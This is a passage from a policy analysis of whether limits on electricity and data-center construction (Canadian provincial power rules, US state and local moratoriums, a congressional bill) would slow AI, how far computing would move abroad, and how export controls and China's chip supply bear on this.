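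British Columbia exempted its older industries (mineral mining, forestry, manufacturing and liquefied natural gas) from having to compete for power, along with hydrogen for domestic use (Government of British Columbia, 2026). Some of these plants use as much electricity as a large data center. The exemptions track jobs and public revenue more closely than electricity use.

British Columbia banned large new cryptocurrency mines but offered AI 300 MW. It scores AI applicants partly on where they are incorporated and how they would keep data from disclosure abroad. These criteria suggest that the province wants AI computing under domestic control, which gives it a reason to admit some AI projects. It had no comparable reason to admit cryptocurrency mines. A government trying to slow AI for safety reasons would face opposition from companies such as Bell and Telus, which have announced large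 projects in the province, and from ministers who want those projects built.

### Would the same rules restrain AI developers?

Québec's price increase would hurt a miner far more than an AI developer. The table applies the rates to both, assuming a Canadian dollar is worth 72 US cents. The miner earns $156 per megawatt-hour before paying for power, as in the earlier example based on Majumder's study of Texas. The AI site is Epoch AI's 1 GW data center, which normally pays $83 per megawatt-hour.

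| Québec electricity rate | US dollars per MWh | Miner's revenue left after power, per MWh | Change in AI site's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large mine now, 6.7¢ per kWh | $48 | $108 | −3% |
| Proposed for large data centers, 13¢ | $94 | $62 | +1% |
| Proposed for mining, 19.5¢ | $140 | $16 | +5% |
| Proposed penalty for unauthorized mining, 50¢ | $360 | −$204 | +23% |

The proposed mining rate would leave the miner $16 to pay for machines, buildings and staff, while raising the AI site's costs by 5 percent. Hydro-Québec's separate rate for large data centers is about double what big industrial customers pay, yet it would leave the AI site's costs within 1 percent of the American average. The rate's stated purpose is to cover the cost of serving those data centers, and it is too low to keep them out.

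Even the 50-cent penalty might not deter AI developers. In the earlier calculation, customers would buy only about a fifth less computing at $380 per megawatt-hour, which is close to the penalty. A developer that was short of sites and expected high revenue could pay the penalty to get power, whereas a miner would shut down.

On-site gas power costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, according to the IEA, which is more than the miner in the table earns. A miner without a grid connection therefore has to close or relocate, as miners did when China banned them in 2021. An AI developer has higher margins, so it can buy generators and stay.

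British Columbia's method is better suited to limiting AI than Québec's, because a cap on quantity doesn't depend on how much the customer can pay. Data centers still bid for the power available under the cap. Winners must pay at least 10 percent more than the standard rate, and BC Hydro has told applicants that a higher bid improves their chances. But the bidding only decides which data centers get that power, so AI developers can't use it to outbid other industries, such as sawmills.

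Defining AI is harder than defining cryptocurrency mining, and a quantity limit rewards whoever can escape the definition. Mining was a single activity that the provinces could name and easily recognize by its specialized machines. AI runs in the same buildings, and often on the same chips, as ordinary cloud services. An operator could start at 5 percent AI and pass 10 percent a year later because its customers had changed what they run. It would not need to install new machines, and BC Hydro would measure the same power demand throughout.

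## What do pauses on building data centers achieve?

A government that can't easily tell AI from other computing can avoid the problem by halting construction of all large data centers. Many American states, counties and cities have tried this. Their pauses have delayed very little construction so far, but many are only months old, and a pause mostly affects sites that would have opened years later.

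### How a pause works in law

A data center needs permission from several authorities. The county or city decides what can go on the land, the state issues environmental permits, and the utility approves the grid connection. A pause usually stops one of them from deciding on applications for a while. The others carry on, so a developer who already has the paused permission, or doesn't need it, can keep building.

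New York was the first state to adopt a statewide pause, which Governor Kathy Hochul ordered on July 14, 2026. It covers sites that can draw 50 MW or more, according to the law firm Davis Polk's summary, *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The state's environment department must set aside these sites' applications for discretionary permits, which require officials to use their judgment. Developers can still get routine registrations, which only require them to meet fixed conditions, and local governments can still issue their own permits.

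The order defines data centers to include ordinary cloud computing and data storage. It exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, as well as Empire AI, a consortium that provides AI computing to New York's universities. A frontier developer might argue that a site for training models counts as a research site. Davis Polk advises clients to consider whether an exemption applies or whether they could shrink a project below 50 MW. By Epoch AI's figures for cooling and a standard rack, a site just under that limit could hold at most about 31,000 GPUs.

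The pause has no firm end date. Another law firm's review, WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, describes it as lasting one year. But Davis Polk notes that it remains in effect until state officials finish a study of data centers' environmental effects, so a delay in the study would extend the pause.

Data centers already operating in New York are unaffected unless they want to expand. The department continues to process any application it declared complete before July 14. Elsewhere, developers have gone to court to protect projects already under way. American law often gives "vested rights" to a developer who has obtained a permit and spent money relying on it. In North Carolina, the company ECO TIP West is using this argument against Chatham County's pause. It says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750 MW data center after the county confirmed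 that the zoning allowed one.

A pause that exempts projects with permits has little effect on construction over the next year or two, because those projects are the ones likely to open soonest.

### State pauses in December 2026

On June 4, New York's legislature passed a bill for a stricter pause than Governor Hochul's. It would stop state permits for one year for data centers of 20 MW or more, but Hochul issued her order instead of acting on the bill. Dalban reported that the bill had not yet reached the governor in early December. The lower threshold would mainly add mid-sized sites, since frontier campuses are far larger than 50 MW.

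Maine nearly acted first when its legislature approved an 18-month pause on new data centers above 20 MW, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it after lawmakers refused to exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay. The state did abolish its tax incentives for data centers, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*. The governor-elect, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause.

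The Texas pause covered far more planned capacity and ended much sooner. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility regulator and ERCOT, the grid operator, to audit every data center project in the connection process before approving any more. Companies had asked for 474 GW of new power, about 90 percent of it for data centers, according to Foley's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Cobler reported in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026) that ERCOT had already planned to audit some of the projects.

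The August order exempted projects that supply their own power, TechSpot reported, so it gave developers another reason to build gas plants. In September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits, which could have held up those plants too, because a gas plant needs an air permit. But two watchdog groups counted 35 permitting actions by Texas regulators in the weeks after Abbott ordered a pause (Baddour 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). The environmental agency said it was complying with the governor's directive.

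Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, and two weeks later the agency resumed reviewing permits (Foxhall, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*, 2026). ERCOT had finished its audit by then, and the agency soon approved a major permit for SpaceX (Focal News, *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause*, 2026). It is less clear whether ERCOT has started approving grid connections again. Hinojosa has promised a new pause after she takes office in January.

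Other states may follow. Oregon's governor asked the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls a de facto moratorium. In October a Virginia state senator proposed a three-year pause. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has also called for a pause (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Texas, Virginia and Georgia are three of the country's main data center states, so pauses there would matter far more than New York's. As of early December, though, the elections had led to promises of state pauses but no new pauses.

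### Counties and cities

By August 2026, local governments had passed more than 530 laws that ban or restrict data centers, according to a count by the news site Heatmap cited in Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*. In September, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers, voted to pause new applications. Memphis, the home of xAI's first large data center, considered a one-year pause but chose a shorter one.

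Many other local governments restricted data centers before any developer had proposed one, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). These laws add to the count of restrictions without blocking any planned capacity, though they may deter future applicants.

Local pauses are also easy to challenge. In May, Hill County became the first Texas county to adopt one. A developer sued for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties generally have no power over zoning, and the commissioners soon replaced the pause with a checklist for developers. The developer dropped its suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees. Imperial County, California, is defending its emergency pause in court against a company that wants to build the largest data center in the state. The company argues that the county must show an immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare, and that local opposition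 doesn't qualify as such a threat.

Voters are now adopting longer-lasting measures than pauses. On November 3, they favored limits in 40 of 41 local ballot contests on data centers (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 17 full or partial bans and only three pauses, all in Maine and each six months long. Eleven of the bans were in Ohio, some in towns around Columbus, where Meta is building one of its largest AI campuses. A developer banned from one town can still try the next, but has fewer options when neighboring towns also pass bans.

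### The bill in Congress

Developers could not avoid a national pause by moving to another state. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on March 25, 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical bill in the House on June 24. The bills would stop construction of data centers of 20 MW and above and restrict exports of AI chips.

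The bill sets no end date for the pause. Construction could resume only after Congress passed laws to protect the public from the dangers of AI, which could take years if legislators couldn't agree. New York and Texas tied their pauses to studies of the grid and the environment, which officials can finish without settling anything about AI.

Neither chamber had passed the bill by early December. It lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

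### How much capacity have pauses blocked?

Published figures for the capacity at stake range from about 2 GW to more than 400 GW because they count very different things.

| What the figure counts | Gigawatts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Data center requests in Texas when the state paused connections | about 430 | Foley |
| Planned US capacity at new political risk after the November elections | 191 | Orennia |
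| Planned capacity in areas with local pauses | about 21 | SemiAnalysis |
| Capacity that local pauses will probably delay | about 2.3 | SemiAnalysis |
| Capacity due to open in 2027 | 38 | SemiAnalysis |

The Texas figure is about five times the state's record peak demand, so most of those projects would not have been built anyway. Many of the projects in Orennia's estimate may also be speculative.

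Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reported in October that SemiAnalysis had checked each affected project and found only three that a local pause was likely to delay. In most other cases, the pause didn't apply to the project's site or permits, or its timing didn't affect the project. For example, a county's pause may not apply inside a city's limits, the developer may already have the permit, or the pause may end before the developer needs one.

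The 2.3 GW is 6 percent of the 38 GW of capacity due in 2027, or about three weeks of construction at that year's pace. Memory production can support only 25 GW of AI servers a year, so some new buildings may have to wait for chips even without pauses.

But this comparison probably understates what pauses will do later. Most sites due to open in 2027 are already under construction, so a pause adopted in 2026 would mainly affect sites opening in 2028 or after. SemiAnalysis also left out the Texas pause on environmental permits and published its count before the November votes. The count also omits any projects that developers never proposed because they expected a refusal.

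### Canceled, delayed or moved

Suppose a county pauses a 500 MW project for a year. If the developer waits, the country has 500 MW less computing for a year and then catches up. If the developer moves to another county and needs a year to get new permits, the national loss is the same, even though the first county never gets a data center. The country loses the 500 MW for good only if the developer gives up and nobody builds a replacement. A tracker that lists the original project as blocked would record the second and third cases the same way.

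Cancellations were rare before most of the pauses began. By February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate had recorded only nine canceled projects, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). More than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were late, but pauses can't explain most of those delays, because governments adopted most of the pauses later.

Other reports have exaggerated the delays. Several news outlets claimed that half of the American capacity due in 2026 would be late or canceled. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) disputes this claim and traces it to a Bloomberg article about electrical equipment from China. Even if the claim had been right, it would have been little evidence of what pauses achieve.

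Dollar totals are harder to interpret than gigawatts. They usually add up developers' announced investments, which may cover several phases over many years. Data Center Watch's first report, in 2025, listed $64 billion in projects blocked or delayed by local opposition, but $46 billion of that was for projects that were only delayed. At the IEA's cost of $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, $64 billion would pay for 1.3 to 1.6 GW. Much of that money would be spent on computers, which a developer can install at another site.

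### Dublin and Amsterdam

Two European pauses are old enough to show what happens over several years. In late 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told the grid operator, EirGrid, to consider whether the local grid had enough capacity before offering a data center a connection. EirGrid then effectively stopped offering new connections around Dublin, where most of the country's data centers are.

Data centers in Ireland kept using more electricity despite the pause. Their share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 23 percent in 2025, and the amount they used nearly doubled, from about 4 TWh to 7.7 TWh. Operators had signed contracts for much more power than they were using, and the pause didn't stop them from filling the sites they already had.

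Growth slowed from about 31 percent in 2022 to 10 percent in 2024. This would fit with operators gradually using up their old contracts, though high energy prices and a lack of grid capacity may also have contributed. If the pause was responsible, it took two or three years to have much effect. Ireland has since replaced the pause with a requirement that large new data centers provide generators on site or nearby.

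Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped accepting new data centers in July 2019. About a year later they lifted the pause and introduced rules on where data centers could be built and how much power they could add. The pause was shorter than the time it takes to build a large data center, so its main result was the new rules.

Developers could also build elsewhere in the Netherlands. Meta planned a very large site at Zeewolde, about 50 kilometers east of Amsterdam, but abandoned it in 2022 after local opposition. Zeewolde had far more open land than Amsterdam, so Meta might have gone there even without the pause. That year the Dutch government halted permits for the largest data centers across most of the country for nine months, which shows how a local dispute can become national when developers look elsewhere.

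### How selective is a pause?

A pause on data centers takes no power away from factories or homes and may leave more for them. Its selectivity ratio relative to those users therefore has no upper limit, as with British Columbia's pause on cryptocurrency mining. Comparing AI with the other computing done in the same data centers is harder.

Suppose data centers use 10 units of electricity, 4 for AI and 6 for everything else, which is roughly the American split based on Our World in Data's figures. Suppose developers plan to add 8 units for AI and 2 for other computing. These planned additions are invented, but they reflect the fact that AI is growing much faster. If a government blocks all the new capacity, AI has 4 units instead of 12, or 67 percent less than planned. Other computing has 6 instead of 8, or 25 percent less. The selectivity ratio is 67/25, or about 2.7.

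AI developers could then outbid other customers for space in existing buildings. If they took over 2 of the 6 units other customers use, AI would have 6 units instead of 12, and other computing would have 4 instead of 8. Both would be 50 percent below plan, so the ratio would be 1. Converting the space would take time, because AI racks draw about ten times as much power as ordinary ones and need liquid cooling. But the longer a pause lasts, the more it resembles a general shortage of computing, in which capacity goes to the highest bidders.

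A high size threshold makes a pause more selective, since it lets small and medium-sized data centers go ahead. It also gives developers a reason to split their projects into smaller sites. For example, twenty-one linked sites of 49 MW would provide slightly more than 1 GW.

Some local rules apply to other industries as well as data centers. In November, voters in Grove City, Ohio, decided that any development using more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day would need their approval. A chip factory as large as TSMC's in Arizona would also need it.

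Existing AI data centers keep running under any of these pauses, and their owners can usually replace old chips with more efficient ones, so companies that already have large sites may gain an advantage over newcomers. A pause could slow AI as a whole while leaving the leading developers further ahead of their rivals.

### The arguments for and against

Supporters most often say that a pause gives governments time to write rules before more data centers are built. New York is using its pause to work out how data centers should pay for grid upgrades and support the communities around them. A data center can operate for decades, so better rules may be worth a year's wait. WilmerHale expects that the requirements governments adopt during a pause may matter more to developers than the pause itself. If so, a pause mostly changes how data centers get built and will disappoint supporters who wanted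 it to slow AI.

People worried about AI risk argue instead that because data centers are large, slow to build and easy to find, a government can enforce a ban on construction even if it can't see what happens inside the computers. Purser's objection that this is a "double-bank shot" applies most strongly to local pauses, because the developer can build in another county. A national pause like the one in the Sanders bill would be much harder to avoid, though some developers would build abroad, as they did when Singapore's pause pushed projects into Malaysia.

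ITIF would prefer that governments speed up grid connections for everyone rather than pause data centers. But data centers account for roughly half of the expected growth in American peak demand, and new lines and power plants take years to build. Supporters of a pause can reply that if all customers are treated alike, the others will still have to wait behind data centers. A government that wants to slow AI would also have no reason to connect data centers faster.

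SemiAnalysis expects the pauses adopted so far to delay about three weeks' worth of data center construction. Koopman and Frazier's claim that pausing data centers means pausing AI may be true of a long national pause, but it doesn't fit delays this small. The estimate also counts against some supporters' hope that local pauses are already slowing frontier research.

Some critics think the pauses are mostly for show. Sid Miller, the Texas agriculture commissioner, called Abbott's August order "all hat and no cattle", TechSpot reported. Permits were being issued again soon after the election, which supports Miller's view, although an audit could still help ERCOT remove speculative projects from its queue.

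Researchers who study data centers' environmental effects worry more about treating very different sites alike. Randolph (2026) reported in *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* that Eric Sjöstedt of Virginia Tech warned against a "blanket solution" because the effects depend on a site's location, power source and cooling system. Jonathan Koomey, who studies energy efficiency, thinks the important question is where to put data centers, since society needs some of them. A pause could move projects from places short of power or water to places with plenty. AI would then do less local damage but have just as much computing.

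## Does the computing move abroad?

A national limit on data centers would push some projects out of the country. The share of the cut that reappears abroad is the leakage:

leakage = extra growth elsewhere ÷ cut at home

If a limit reduces AI computing in the United States by 10 GW and other countries build 6 GW more than they otherwise would have, leakage is 60 percent and the net global reduction is 4 GW. AI computing is expanding in many countries anyway, so any estimate of leakage depends on a guess about how much those countries would have built without the limit.

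Depp (2026), in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, puts leakage close to 100 percent, writing that a banned facility "simply goes elsewhere." Leakage this high is most likely when chips are scarcer than power, as they seem to be worldwide in late 2026.

Suppose chip makers can supply 25 GW of AI servers in a year, and American sites would take 18 GW of them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that roughly the same share, 72 percent, of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States. A limit then blocks 10 GW of the American installations, and the chip makers look for other buyers. If foreign sites have 6 GW of spare power, they take that much and leakage is 60 percent. If they have 10 GW to spare, leakage is 100 percent and the limit has only changed where the chips run. If they have none, the chips sit in warehouses or the makers produce fewer.

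Moving a data center project abroad adds little cost, because chips and servers account for about 80 percent of a data center's capital cost and sell for similar prices everywhere. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models a 100 MW AI data center in ten countries. A site in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the best location, is worth only 3.5 percent more over its life than one in the United States. A one-year delay costs an American site about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its value, which drops the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

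In the same model, doubling the price of electricity adds $441 million to the costs of an American site. A power tax could therefore change which country hosts computing even if it barely reduces the world total. However, the model compares single sites, and a country that ranks first for one site may not be able to host fifty.

Frontier AI research can move abroad more easily than the computing that serves customers. Some countries' privacy laws require certain data to stay in the country, and uses such as live translation may need computers near the users. Training can be done far from users because no customer is waiting for an answer, although copyright law might make it difficult in some places.

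### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

The best-documented case of computing leaving a country followed China's ban on cryptocurrency mining in June 2021. China's share of the world's bitcoin mining had already fallen from about 75 percent in September 2019 to about 46 percent in April 2021.

After the ban, the bitcoin network's total computing power fell to 57 exahashes per second (EH/s) on June 27, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). An exahash is a billion billion guesses at the puzzle that miners compete to solve. By December 21 the network had recovered to 194 EH/s, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248 EH/s.

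The United States gained the most, with its share rising from 11 percent in January 2021 to 35 percent in August and 38 percent in January 2022. Kazakhstan had 18 percent in August, but power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown then forced miners there to stop temporarily. The government also raised their taxes and began to crack down on unregistered mines, and by January the country's share had fallen to 13 percent. A country that takes in displaced computing can also run short of power and impose its own limits.

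Many miners never left China. The country's reported share fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22 percent in September and was still 21 percent in January 2022. Nobody could have built that many hidden mines in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks many miners had kept working and disguised their location with foreign proxy servers. If so, the Centre's figures for other countries are also less reliable. Four years after the ban, China still had about 14 percent of the world's mining, according to an estimate by the mining company Luxor reported by Bitcoin News.

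Leakage may have been less than 100 percent despite the quick recovery. American mining had grown by two-thirds in the first half of 2021, mostly before China's ban, helped by cheap power and favorable state laws. Bitcoin's high price gave miners everywhere a reason to expand, so the network would probably have been larger by December without the ban.

AI computing would take longer to move than cryptocurrency mining, because a large AI site takes about two years to build, while a mining machine needs little more than electricity, a fan and an internet connection. AI computing would also be harder to hide, because satellites can photograph the rows of cooling equipment at a gigawatt campus. China's covert miners relied on small, scattered sites and off-grid power.

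### Singapore and Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019. It is a small island with little room for power plants, and data centers used about 7 percent of its electricity in 2020. The pause ended in January 2022, but the government allocated only about 80 MW to new projects in its first round, in 2023.

Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, had about 10 MW of data centers in 2021. By 2024, industry counts were above 1 GW, including sites that were planned or under construction. Singapore had taken decades to build about 1.4 GW. It probably wouldn't have added another gigawatt in three years, so a large part of Johor's growth is unlikely to have been displaced from Singapore.

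Land and power are cheaper in Johor, and most of its boom came after 2022, when demand for AI rose sharply. Chinese companies also wanted to rent American chips that they couldn't import. The pause probably influenced where the first developers went, and Johor then attracted customers who might never have considered Singapore.

### Who could host 10 gigawatts?

Under Epoch AI's assumptions about cooling and use, 10 GW of AI computing needs about 71 TWh of electricity a year. The table compares that with how much each possible host generates. The first three totals come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and the last two are rough estimates.

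| Host | Electricity generated per year | Share needed for 10 GW of AI | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 9,500 TWh | under 1% | US limits on chip exports |
| India | 1,900 TWh | 4% | slow power lines and land disputes |
| Gulf states | 800 TWh | 9% | war and small grids |
| Nordic countries | just over 400 TWh | about 17% | transmission bottlenecks |
| Malaysia | just under 200 TWh | over a third | small grid and US chip licenses |

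Other rich countries would also struggle to supply the power. Epoch AI calculates that 30 GW of AI would take about a quarter of Japan's power generation, half of France's and 90 percent of Britain's. Even 10 GW would be a heavy load for any of them.

The Gulf is the fastest place to build data centers. A large project in the UAE takes about 22 months from approval to running chips, compared with 24 in the United States, partly because officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI first. But in March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that if the conflict is prolonged, the UAE would fall to sixth place in their ranking, and a site there would be worth 7.8 percent less than an American one.

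India has a much larger grid and offers foreign operators a 20-year tax holiday, but building there is slow. The company Colt opened a 100 MW data center in Mumbai six years after buying the land. Finland grants permits quickly and has plenty of wind power, but some regions lack the transmission lines to carry it.

Malaysia has experience from Johor's data center boom, but its supply of advanced AI chips now depends on American export licenses. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to send these chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the rule to reduce demand at Southeast Asia's data centers, and at Malaysia's most of all, as 박 (2026) reported in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*.

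These hosts together could probably take 10 GW, but only over several years. If they need two years to open the first extra sites and can then add 2 GW a year beyond their existing plans, leakage would be zero for two years, reach 20 percent by the end of the third year and 60 percent by the end of the fifth. A limit lasting one or two years would then delay a lot of computing without much of it moving abroad, while a longer one would gradually lose its effect.

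China has the electricity to host far more than 10 GW, but it is short of chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that one of the country's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. They estimated the site's power capacity from the cooling units visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips it probably held. Its estimated computing capacity is about 7 percent of that of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the world's largest site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Inner Mongolia site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

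Larger Chinese sites are coming. The state-run newspaper Global Times reported the opening of a campus planned for 2 GW (*Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan*, 2026). The AI developer DeepSeek reportedly intends to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in the same region (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). The planned power is a poor guide to how much computing these sites will do, because Huawei has to make the chips first.

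### Moving abroad or changing hands

If OpenAI trains a model in Abu Dhabi instead of Texas, the computing leaves the United States but OpenAI still has it. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and they can install it in many countries. Most frontier developers rent their chips, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes, so they can also move by renting from a foreign provider.

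In the earlier example of a 10 GW limit with 60 percent leakage, 6 GW reappears abroad. If American firms run it, they end up 4 GW short and their rivals gain nothing. If Chinese firms run it, American firms end up 10 GW short and their lead over Chinese firms shrinks by 16 GW. The world loses 4 GW either way, so someone who wants to slow AI would find both outcomes about equally disappointing. Someone who fears losing a lead to China would find the first tolerable and the second alarming.

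Relocation still changes who has power over the computing. The host country can tax a data center, inspect it or cut off its electricity, and the owner's home government can regulate the owner. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, caution that neither hosting a data center nor being home to its owner gives a government control by itself.

Chinese developers could gain from an American limit in three ways. They could buy the chips that American sites no longer had room for, if the US government allowed the sales. They could rent computing in other countries, which American rules generally permitted until November 2026. They could also use smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI compute.

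### What would reduce leakage?

The November rule closes much of the rental route. Exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know the receiving data center will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, and operators can't avoid it by spreading the work over linked sites.

But the rule would do little to stop American companies from moving their computing abroad. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the new license requirement in the five named countries, as long as the exporter reports the shipment. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) predicts that this will give American cloud companies an advantage over other operators in Thailand. If the United States limited data centers while keeping this exemption, its own companies could build them in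 those five countries without the new license.

The same rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. It was the closest the United States has come to a tool for deciding how much computing each country gets.

The moratorium bill in Congress would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without similar rules. In the earlier example, foreign sites with 6 GW of spare power could no longer buy the 6 GW of servers, and leakage in new American-designed chips would fall close to zero. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, but the United States already applies its export rules to foreign-made chips that rely on American technology.

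Such a ban would not affect chips that are already abroad, and it would cut off allies as well as rivals. Nvidia would lose most of its foreign customers, some of whom might turn to Huawei, though Huawei can't yet make enough chips for China. Officials would also have to decide what counts as a similar rule, because a country could pass a pause that exempts its largest projects and then cite it to request chips.

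Export rules also depend on other governments to enforce them. Malaysia requires a permit to re-export American AI chips, and its officials stopped a $12.2 million shipment of servers declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports a far larger gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. In December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister told parliament that the country lacked proper records of who was buying the chips, and asked the United States for a list, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

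Agreements between governments could keep computing from moving abroad without an export ban. The United States and China have received about 82 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022, so a deal between them would cover most of it. But other countries would then have a strong reason to stay out of the deal, since a single 100 MW site is worth about $10 billion over its life. Governments could use satellite images to check that nobody was building new campuses. A cap on chips would be harder to check, because Cottier and Bye's highest estimate for the Horinger site is almost four times their lowest.

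Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to approve one another's data centers quickly. They say their aim is to keep AI development centered in democratic countries, not to speed it up overall. But fast approval in Finland or Canada would give displaced American projects somewhere to go.

### Would a limit hand the lead to China?

The most common objection to acting alone is that the computing would move abroad. If American construction slows while China's speeds up, the leading models may eventually be Chinese. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that a narrower lead puts more pressure on American developers to cut corners on safety. Even people who care only about AI risk might then prefer no limit to a unilateral one.

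The main reply is that China is far behind in computing and that an American limit on power wouldn't give it any chips. China already has more than enough land and electricity for every chip it can make. Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and Epoch AI expects its share to be around 1 percent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its domestic supply that year, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

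The United States also has far more computing than China. By Epoch AI's count, it has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the US share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at 75 percent and China's at 15 percent, a ratio of 5. If an American limit cut the US stock by a fifth and none of that computing moved to China, the ratio would fall from 7 to a little under 6, or from 5 to 4.

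How long the limit lasts matters more than that first loss. If American computing capacity stopped growing while China's doubled every year (an invented and probably generous rate), China would catch up in two to three years. A one-year pause would leave the United States well ahead, but a pause with no end date, like the one in the Sanders bill, might not.

The reply also assumes that Washington, which has already loosened its export controls once, will keep them tight. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption that it would refuse exports of certain chips to China with case-by-case review. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself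 until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so on Epoch AI's smuggling figures, that sale would more than double China's total AI compute. If a limit at home left Nvidia with unsold chips, it would have a stronger reason to lobby for such sales.

A lead in computing also doesn't guarantee an equal lead in models. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Developers with less computing can make up some of the difference through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. If American developers slowed down, their Chinese rivals would have weaker models to copy but more time to catch up.

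People who want both to slow AI and to stay ahead of China face a trade-off. If American firms can move their computing to Finland or the UAE, the American lead is fairly safe, but AI hardly slows. Stopping them from moving makes a limit on electricity, land or transmission effective, but most of the loss then falls on American developers, and their lead shrinks unless China accepts a limit too.

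## How much does a shortage of computing slow AI progress?

Even when a limit reduces the world's AI computing, it may slow everyday AI use before it slows progress at the frontier, because developers can cut service to customers before they cut research.

### Serving customers or doing research

Frontier developers spend half or more of their compute on research and development. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers that year. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute, and less than a third of it went to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

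The last column of the table shows how far service would have to fall if the developer lost 20 percent of its compute and did not cut research at all.

| Developer | Share for R&D | Share for customers | Fall in service after a 20% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 74% | about 26% | about 75% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | about 50% | 40% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most | under a third | over 60% |

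The Lawrence Berkeley assumption that serving customers uses most of AI's electricity applies to the whole industry, including the many companies that run AI without developing frontier models. Frontier developers could therefore free up less computing by cutting service to customers than that assumption suggests. But their computing normally grows several-fold a year, so a moderate shortage would mean turning away new customers more than dropping existing ones.

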